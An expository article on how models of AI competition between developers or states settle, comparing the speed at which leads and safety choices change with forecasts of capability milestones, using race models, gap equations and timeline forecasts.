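# Transient dynamics and equilibria in models of AI competition

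## What equilibrium and transient mean in a model of AI competition

A model of AI competition is a set of equations, or a game, that describes how rival developers, whether companies or countries, advance and respond to one another. Modellers usually report an equilibrium, the state or pattern of behaviour in which the competition settles. The transient is the part of the model's path before it settles. *Long-living transients in ecological models* (Morozov, Feudel and colleagues, 2025) describes how ecologists also used to concentrate on settled behaviour but have more recently turned to transients, some of which last hundreds of generations. In AI competition the transient matters because developers may reach a milestone before anything has settled. A milestone is a capability level that changes the competition so much that the earlier model no longer applies.

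### A gap that outlasts the milestone

A model of AI competition can track the gap in capability between a leader and a follower. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI deployment and hardware, all in logarithms. Sytsma notes that a convergence rate of −0.14 a year corresponds to a half-life of about five years, which means that, absent other forces, half of the quality gap closes in that time.

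AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposes, "for the sake of example", that developers working at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

With a five-year half-life, the share of the gap that remains after $t$ years is $2^{-t/5}$, which is 81 percent at the 18-month milestone. A leader whose systems start out twice as good as the follower's still has systems 1.76 times as good at that point. The model correctly predicts convergence, but that prediction is nearly useless for judging who leads at the milestone.

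Neither number is a measurement. Sytsma simulates quality-gap rates from −0.30 to +0.50 a year. At the fastest closing rate, 64 percent of the gap would still remain after 18 months, and at any positive rate the gap grows. Other models run on a much faster clock. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies an agreement between two AI powers to pause development, and there diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. That is a half-life of about six and a half months. If nothing else moved the gap, only 15 percent of it would remain at month 18, and a verdict of convergence would be quite informative. (Gan fitted the rate to a scenario, so it is no more a measurement than the five years.)

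Some evidence points to fast adjustment, at least on benchmarks. MeriTalk (2026), reporting on a Stanford study, put the top US model 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026, after the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. But a lead in published test scores is different from Sytsma's quality gap, and it leaves out whatever the laboratories have not released. The five-year case shows what can happen when settling is slow and the milestone is close, but whether it describes the next few years is an open empirical question.

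### State, path and rest point

The state of a model is the list of numbers it needs in order to work out what happens next. In the simplest case there is only one, the gap $G$. A path is the succession of states that follows from a given start. Gan's simplified version has a leader advancing at a steady speed $\nu$ and a follower whose own research advances at speed $a$, while diffusion removes a share $\delta$ of the gap each month:

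$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \nu - a - \delta G$$

A rest point is a state that does not change once the model reaches it. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives $G^* = (\nu - a)/\delta$. The full path is

$$G(t) = G^* + (G_0 - G^*)\,e^{-\delta t}$$

where $G_0$ is the starting gap. The first term is the equilibrium. The second term is the transient, a displacement from the rest point that shrinks as time passes. An analyst who reports only $G^*$ has dropped the second term, which is harmless if $\delta t$ is large and misleading if it is small.

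The rest point is stable because a small displacement from it shrinks over time. The eigenvalue is the rate at which such a displacement grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). In this equation the eigenvalue is $-\delta$, so the half-life of a displacement is $\ln 2/\delta$, or roughly $0.69/\delta$. The two speeds $\nu$ and $a$ affect where the gap settles but not the half-life, which depends only on $\delta$. A policy that speeds up the leader therefore moves the rest point without changing the half-life.

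An example with invented numbers shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose the leader starts 30 points ahead and gains 1 point a month, the follower gains 1.5 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap's rest point is −5, so the follower wins in the long run. But the gap takes 19.5 months to reach zero. At month 18 the leader is still ahead by 0.8 points, so if the milestone falls then, predicting the winner from the rest point would be wrong. Gan's proposition explicitly allows for a terminal milestone that comes before the follower overtakes.

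In Gan's model, diffusion stops once the follower is in front, so the equation above no longer holds after the crossing, and its rest point of −5 is not an equilibrium of the model. With these speeds, the gap would pass −5 and the follower would go on widening its lead by half a point a month for as long as the model ran.

### Two gaps at once

With two variables, the state moves around a plane instead of along a line, so more kinds of motion are possible. In Sytsma's simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the horizontal axis is the quality gap, the vertical axis is the deployment gap, and the origin is parity. Each gap tends to change at its own rate. Each also feeds the other, since wider deployment yields experience that improves quality, and better quality makes wider deployment worthwhile. An arrow at every point gives the direction the state moves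 next, and a path follows the arrows.

Such a system has two eigenvalues, and in the cases that matter here each corresponds to a direction in the plane. If both are negative, every path ends at parity. Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, in which leads erode and the feedbacks are weak, has eigenvalues of about −0.18 and −0.32 per year as long as hardware is not a binding constraint. The −0.18 eigenvalue sets the speed of the last part of the approach to parity, because the faster-decaying component has mostly disappeared by then.

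If one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, the rest point is a saddle, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario is an example. Each gap on its own would shrink at 0.2 a year, but each feeds the other at 0.9, so with hardware again set aside the eigenvalues are +0.7 and −1.1. A bloc that leads equally in quality and deployment sees both gaps double about once a year. A bloc ahead in quality and behind in deployment by the same logarithmic amount would slide back to parity. If the two amounts differ slightly, the bloc first approaches parity and then diverges from it. The delay before it diverges is called crawl-by, and an observer who watched only the approach would report convergence.

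Considering the second variable also helps us avoid reading too much into the first. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay with the same title as the report, Sytsma points out that economic dynamics and capability dynamics run on different timescales, so cheap, efficient models can close a capability gap while leaving the deployment and infrastructure gaps open.

Some models have more than one stable rest point. The University of Pennsylvania's *Applied Dynamical Systems* gives the example of a magnetic pendulum swinging over two magnets, which eventually stops at one or the other. The set of starting states from which the pendulum ends at a given magnet is that magnet's basin of attraction. The starting state can also matter for competitors. In a two-species model in *Transient phenomena in ecology*, by Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, a species that starts above a density of about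 0.07 tends to settle at 0.58, and one that starts below it tends to die out. Predicting which outcome occurs therefore requires knowing the starting state as well as the rest points. If a model of AI competition had stable rest points at both parity and dominance, we would need to know today's gaps between competitors to predict which one it would reach.

In *Transient Dynamics in Ecology, and magnets?*, Hastings says a transient must last "longer than you'd think" to count as long. For ecologists, that means roughly dozens of generations, enough for the transient to be mistaken for the final state. Generations aren't a useful measure for AI developers, so it makes more sense to judge a transient's length against the period in question. If we want to know what happens by a milestone 18 months away, a three-year transient is long.

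### Three meanings of equilibrium

So far, equilibrium has meant a rest point. Writers on AI competition also use the word in at least two other senses. The phrase "before equilibrium is reached" changes or loses its meaning depending on which sense is used.

A strategic equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and it need not involve time. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), AI developers divide investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and each maximises its win rate against the others minus its costs. In one example, the first developer invests everything in one capability and the second invests everything in the other, and neither can do better by switching. The game has no time dimension, so no transient precedes this equilibrium. The paper treats whether performance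 levels converge over time as a separate question.

Other strategic equilibria specify a whole path. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed below one. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to develop at full speed in every state.

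Suppose the threshold rises at 0.6 a year and the firms start level with it. By racing, they get 0.6 above it after 18 months and 2 above it after five years, and the gap keeps growing without limit. Nothing in this model ever comes to rest, but the firms are in equilibrium from the first day, so there is no period before equilibrium to study.

When the risk is high enough, the same game has a second kind of equilibrium, called pacing. Tied firms that start moderately far above the safety threshold pause until it catches up, then advance alongside it for ever. If they start 0.9 above the threshold and it again rises at 0.6 a year, they pause for 18 months. Their distance above the threshold goes through a transient during the pause and then settles at zero, but their strategies are in equilibrium throughout. The model has no risk at or below the threshold, so all of the disaster risk on this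 path falls within the transient, and a reader who looked only at the settled state would miss it.

A modeler can give strategies a settling time only by adding a rule for how players who start out of equilibrium learn or imitate their way towards it. The strategies then become part of the state, and the strategic equilibrium becomes a candidate rest point of the learning process. The settling time comes from the added rule and can't be worked out from the original game alone.

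The third meaning applies to random processes. A stationary distribution is the long-run share of time that such a process spends in each of its states. Suppose two developers are always either both pacing or both racing. In any month of pacing there is a 2 percent chance that they start racing, and in any month of racing there is a 1 percent chance that they return to pacing. In the long run they race two thirds of the time. They never stop switching, so neither state is a rest point, but the probability of finding them in each state gradually settles. If they start out pacing, the probability that they are racing at month 18 is 28 percent, less than half the long-run figure of 67 percent. "Before equilibrium" makes sense here if it refers to these probabilities, though the actual developers will live through only one run of the process.

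### The order of work

These distinctions suggest an order for analyzing a model. The order matters somewhat, because a settling time is meaningful only if the model settles.

1. Identify the equilibrium. Is the reported result a rest point, a set of strategies or a long-run distribution?
2. Compare clocks. Convert the model's unit of time into months and set it beside the likely arrival of the milestone.
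3. Compute the settling time, which is how long the model takes to come within a stated distance of its long-run behaviour. The stated distance makes a large difference. With a five-year half-life, closing 90 percent of the gap takes almost 17 years.
4. Find the cause of any delay. Weak convergence everywhere is one possibility. Others are a nearby saddle, a ghost (a slow region left where a rest point has just vanished) or a slow manifold, along which the system drifts after its fast variables have adjusted.
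5. Choose the outputs. If the milestone comes first, the gap on that date and the risk accumulated by then deserve more weight than the resting place.
6. Time the intervention, since the same measure can have quite different effects early and late on a path.
7. Check for error. A transient depends on starting values and rates that a rest point can often do without, so there is more to get wrong.

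## Identifying which kind of equilibrium a model reports

You can usually tell what kind of equilibrium a model of AI competition has by checking whether the model includes time, whether players can revise their choices, whether the reported result is a path, a limit or a long-run average, and what ends the game. Abstracts often leave out some of these details, so it's worth looking for them in the model's set-up before reading the results.

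### Time, revision and endings

A model can include time without letting players revise their choices. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab chooses one share of its computing power for capability research and keeps it, even though the model measures time in months. A model can also allow revision without measuring calendar time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions, but we can't date the fifth interaction without knowing how far apart they are.

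Models also differ in how much they let firms revise their choices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews older economic models of research races. In some, firms make a single investment choice. In others, they commit at the start to a plan that varies over time, or they observe their rivals' progress and respond to it. A model with committed plans produces a path, but a firm that unexpectedly falls behind doesn't change its plan, so an analyst can't use the model to predict how a rival will react to a surprise.

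Readers can tell a path from a limit or an average by checking what the reported number depends on. A result for a stated date, or from a stated starting gap, describes a path. A result that holds only as time goes to infinity is a limit, and the share of time that firms spend cutting corners is a long-run average. Static models produce none of these three kinds of result.

How a model ends determines where the milestone falls in it. In some race models, the first powerful AI ends the game, so everything the players do comes before the milestone. Such a model may compress this whole period into one decision, which is a fair criticism, but it doesn't ignore the period. Sytsma's equations for two economic blocs have no such end point, so an analyst has to add the milestone separately.

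### A race with a single choice

Later papers often return to the static race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, so the losers' precautions have no effect on the risk.

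A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write the payoff to team $i$ as

$$u_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if team } i \text{ has the highest score} \\ (1-e)\,s_{\text{top}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

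where $s_{\text{top}}$ is the winner's safety. When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly decides the race and skimping on precautions gains a team little. When $\mu$ is small, a weak team can win by taking risks.

What the teams choose depends on what they know:

- **No information.** No team knows any capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cost is extra disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, or at full safety if that number is above 1.
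- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability $x$. It chooses $s(x) = x/(en - e + 1)$, again with a ceiling of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. Let $\Delta$ be the top team's lead over the second. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up has to go $\Delta$ lower to win, for a payoff of at most $s - \Delta$. Staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. Undercutting therefore pays only if $es > \Delta$, and the leader can afford safety of $\Delta/e$, or full safety if its lead is at least $e$.

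Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these values:

| Capability range $\mu$ | Enmity $e$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds throughout their model. Whether private or public information is riskier depends on the parameters, as the last row shows. With private information, the winner takes risks only if it is a weak team, and a weak team can win only if all the teams are weak. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which can also happen among strong teams.

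The finding on information is less robust than the one on enmity. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their two-state race, a state with performance $k_i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if $m=1$ and 98 percent of the time if $m=20$. They find that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. So anyone who wants to use the 2013 result to argue that labs should hide their progress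 from one another first has to show that small leads decide the AI race.

### Market fragmentation and speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a related model to study market structure. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so total speed rises and AGI, once it arrives, is more likely to end in doom.

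Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

The same cutoff matters for policies that restrict computing power. More resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI, but their effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because developers can spend more on safety alongside capability. A cap on resources could then delay AGI but raise the risk of doom.

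Fudenberg and Koh describe this model as an enriched version of Armstrong and colleagues' static game. Its results include an expected arrival, but that is a consequence of how the firms split their resources. Firms in the model don't change the split as they watch one another advance.

An earlier paper, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players choose how loosely to restrict a technology, and a catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice passes an unknown threshold. Competition makes the players reckless, but two competitors are worse than three or more if the prize is small relative to the loss from a catastrophe. With many players, a slight loosening by one player is less likely to change who wins. The incentive to loosen is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$ for $N$ players, which is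 0.25 for two and 0.16 for five.

The disagreement seems to come from how the models treat safety. In Polborn's model, restraint does not directly lower a player's payoff, and the risk depends only on the least careful player. In the 2026 model, players divide the same resources between speed and safety. This second assumption looks closer to AI development, where speed and safety both require chips and researchers.

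### Applying a one-shot result to a race in progress

One-shot models are most useful for finding the direction of incentives. Bova and colleagues use the 2013 race model to evaluate a windfall clause, a commitment by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, which affects safety choices in the same way as lower enmity. Suppose enmity is 1, every firm pledges half of the prize, and firms consider a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to 0.625. With public information and a lead of 0.5, the winner's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The exact numbers don't mean much because nobody has measured enmity, but the direction is informative, and the model doesn't need to represent time to find it.

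Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in a race that takes some time, each team would reduce its precautions slightly, then slightly more, until the teams reach the equilibrium. They don't say how fast this would happen. Suppose two teams with no information, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$ start at full safety, and each cuts its safety by 0.02 a month. They need 25 months to reach the equilibrium level of 0.5. If one of them builds the AI in month 18, its safety is still 0.64, so the risk of disaster is 36 percent and the equilibrium figure of 50 percent is too pessimistic. If the teams cut safety much faster, the equilibrium figure would be about right. We can't determine from the static model which case applies.

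A one-shot game also leaves out the order of moves, which can change the equilibria. In Polborn's game, maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because if everyone else is reckless, a cautious player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. Less reckless equilibria can also exist. But if the players move one after another, only the best of the simultaneous-move equilibria survives. An analyst who knows only that the players are in some equilibrium of the one-shot game can't tell whether it is a safe one.

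The public-information formula $s_{\text{top}} = \Delta/e$ does depend on the starting position, through the current lead, but that lead stays fixed for the whole race. So laggards never catch up, and expecting to be caught never makes a leader hurry.

### A race in which the laggard can catch up

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add that movement in a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Two states compete for a decisive advantage, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, and each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. More capable versions are more likely to win, but versions closer to the limit of a state's knowledge are more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology is safe and reliable. The game continues until a state wins or a disaster occurs.

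Stafford and colleagues report a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each state's action depends only on the current position in the race, here whether it leads, lags or is tied, and at what knowledge level. The states play this equilibrium from the first period. The paper then calculates the probability that the race ends in disaster from each starting position, focusing on the least dangerous equilibrium where there are several.

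In one model of AI competition, a close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In one example, a deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a deployment one level below the limit has a 1 percent chance. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, the laggard deploys at its limit and accepts the 11 percent risk. Once it catches up, it can deploy something equally capable at a 1 percent risk, so the overall risk falls. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits, and the risk rises when it catches up.

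Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In another example, with fairly low enmity, the laggard holds back as long as its riskiest deployment has more than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. A small safety improvement that lowers the chance to just below that threshold leads both states to deploy at the limit of their knowledge, and the overall risk rises.

This model has a starting position and a sequence of periods, but still no dates. In the first example, a state has a 1 percent chance of gaining a level each period, so a level takes 100 periods on average. In the second, the chance is 25 percent and the average is four periods. Neither figure can inform a forecast until someone decides how long a period lasts.

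### Sorting models by their clocks

The table below sorts the main kinds of model by clock and result. Its evolutionary example is a game by Han and colleagues. According to Bova and colleagues, firms in this game learn from one another and often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a reason to follow them. The state-dependent row includes Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

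| Kind of model | Examples | What the clock measures | What the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Armstrong and colleagues; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No sequence of decisions; each player chooses once | Equilibrium safety or speed, and the resulting risk |
| Evolutionary | Han and colleagues | Rounds of learning or imitation | Long-run share of time that firms spend on each strategy |
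| Gap-based | Sytsma | Years | Rates at which leads grow or shrink, and where they end up |
| Fixed-policy | Gan | Months | Arrival dates and cumulative hazard for research shares that labs choose once |
| State-dependent | Stafford and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh | Periods of unspecified length, or continuous time | Action in each state, and the path or disaster risk that follows |

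## Putting the milestone and the competition on the same clock

Models of AI competition rarely give a date for the milestone, even when reaching it ends the model. An analyst has to take the date from forecasts and compare it with how fast the competition adjusts. Forecasts differ by years, but some parts of the competition adjust so quickly, and others so slowly, that the comparison often gives the same result whichever forecast is right.

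### A milestone that can be dated

AGI makes a poor milestone because people can't agree on whether it has already arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines two statements that followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there," but neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

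A milestone defined by a test score also needs to specify the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents have to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra would have passed a 90 percent milestone only with the adapter.

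The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do:

- **Automated Coder (AC)** is an AI that the leading company would find so useful that it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
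- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

These definitions pick out events that would change the competition, whereas reaching a benchmark score may not change it. Their weakness is that no company actually has to make the choice, so outsiders would have to infer the date from something measurable, such as how much AI speeds up a company's engineers.

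The right milestone also depends on the model. For example, Sytsma's model of two economic blocs assumes AI that can perfectly substitute for human labour, so the arrival of such AI would be closer to the start of the model than to its end.

### Forecasts and how their makers reached them

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which gives their probability distributions for when AC will arrive. The table gives the dates by which each of them thought AC had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, assuming developers go as fast as technically feasible.

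| Forecaster | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They combined three methods, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, on revenue, and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred the last, which has a simple version. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work. Reaching AC would require making them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months per doubling, which gives May 2028.

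The arrival date of AC is sensitive to the inputs. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, AC arrives in November 2027. If AI currently makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast, AC arrives in May 2029. That speedup was the top of the range that the evaluation group METR found in a study, although METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part.

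By November the forecasts had changed a lot. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. The forecasters all now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

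Lifland and colleagues' methods give a range of dates for SAR. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated paths that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These results are not fully independent, because several rely on information about one company, Anthropic. The group also says it published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

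In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project supposed a gap of 18 months between AC and TED-AI. The new forecast leaves little room for a gap that long. Adding 18 months to Kokotajlo's August median for AC would put TED-AI in about May 2029.

Evidence from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points towards later dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six leading models attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, with one try each and no human help. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best ones did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, skills that SAR would need. Eleven tasks from one organisation is a small sample, though, and the result may soon be out of date. The same newsletter reports that leading models went in six months from struggling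 to beat a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty.

Google DeepMind's founders expect milestones similar to the AI Futures Project's, but with slower progress at the end. Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives it a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. According to Kanchwala's (2026) *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years.

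The record of earlier forecasts can help us judge how much to trust these dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected too little. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

Such forecasts are unstable, and the AI Futures Project's own have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found measured progress running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to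 mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, about two years earlier than it had been roughly eight months before.

So it's better to try several waiting times than to rely on one. If a milestone that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving each month, then in November a 35 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 corresponded to a median wait of 22 months, and a 65 percent chance to nine months. Two years is a reasonable round number, though perhaps a little long for the AI Futures Project's forecast and too short for Legg's full AGI.

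### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of catching up compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a common index and counts the days between the two releases. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

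Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out, 29 days earlier. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next good release, so a single reading can mislead by a month or more.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on how long a task models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the period in which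 it was made, so it's a mistake to judge all models by a single set of benchmarks.

It's also easy to see a trend in the lag that isn't there. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line on one index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that same day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days using a related index. Dborin didn't believe the trend line. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the lag had stayed just under five months throughout the period.

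A steady lag tells us where the gap rests, and what we need is how fast the gap returns there after something disturbs it. Gan's equation for the gap connects the two. Measure the gap in months of the leader's progress, so that the leader's speed is 1. The lag then rests at $L = (1-a)/\delta$, where $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research and $\delta$ the monthly rate of diffusion, and a disturbance has a half-life of

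$$\frac{\ln 2}{\delta} \approx \frac{0.69\,L}{1-a}$$

With a lag of three months, the half-life is about two months if the follower relies entirely on copying, about four months if its own research runs at half the leader's speed, and about ten months if it runs at 80 percent. So the same measured lag can mean quite different settling times.

Cases where a leader suddenly jumped ahead are more informative. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. This is only one case, but it suggests that a half-life of six months is, if anything, too long for publicly released capabilities.

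As Raschka notes, labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If the leader keeps its best model in-house for three months before release, the follower's true lag is three months longer than the measured one.

### What takes years to build

Hardware adjusts more slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there about three and a half years later, in late 2024. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got its first large computing cluster in Memphis running in 122 days, though it used an existing factory building. A site that has to wait for chips or a grid connection will take longer.

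Construction time is a delay, not a half-life, because a factory closes none of the gap until it is finished and may then close a lot of it. The useful number is therefore the chance that the milestone arrives before the building opens. If the median wait for the milestone is $T$ and construction takes $D$, this chance is $1 - 2^{-D/T}$. With a two-year median wait, the chance is 70 percent for a factory that takes three and a half years and 11 percent for a data centre that takes 122 days.

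Some leads last even longer. Arbel and Tokson point out that leads in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology used to print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on industrial capacity, huge investment and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down.

### How much of a displacement is left

For anything that decays smoothly, one formula covers the whole comparison. Suppose a milestone arrives at a constant rate $m$, so that the chance of its arriving at around time $t$ is proportional to $m e^{-mt}$. Meanwhile a displacement, such as an unusually large lead, decays at rate $k$, so that a share $e^{-kt}$ of it remains. Averaging over all the possible arrival times gives the expected share that remains when the milestone arrives:

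$$\int_0^\infty m e^{-mt}\, e^{-kt}\, dt = \frac{m}{m+k}$$

If the median wait is $T$ and the half-life is $h$, then $m = \ln 2/T$ and $k = \ln 2/h$, and the formula becomes $h/(h+T)$.

| Half-life of the displacement | Median wait of 9 months | Median wait of 2 years | Median wait of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 6 months | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 years | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
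| 5 years | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If the milestone is two years away, a lead in published capabilities will have mostly disappeared by then, and an analyst can use the model's long-run value with little error. A displacement with a five-year half-life, like the quality gap in Sytsma's example, will mostly remain. Sytsma assumes that AI can already replace human labour, so applying that half-life to the present is questionable. A model can contain both kinds of variable, so it makes sense to do this calculation for each one separately.

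These are averages over outcomes that can differ widely. With a six-month half-life, only 6 percent of the displacement would remain if the milestone arrived after exactly two years. The average is 20 percent because the milestone might come early. It has a 16 percent chance of arriving within six months, when more than half of the displacement is left.

The constant arrival rate is a simplification, but it fits Kokotajlo's August forecast fairly well. With his median, a constant rate puts the 90 percent date in late 2030, and his own was April 2030. It fits Lifland's forecast less well, giving a 90 percent date of late 2037 when his was October 2070. For someone with Lifland's views, the formula overstates how much of a slow displacement will be left, because it leaves out most of the probability of very late arrivals.

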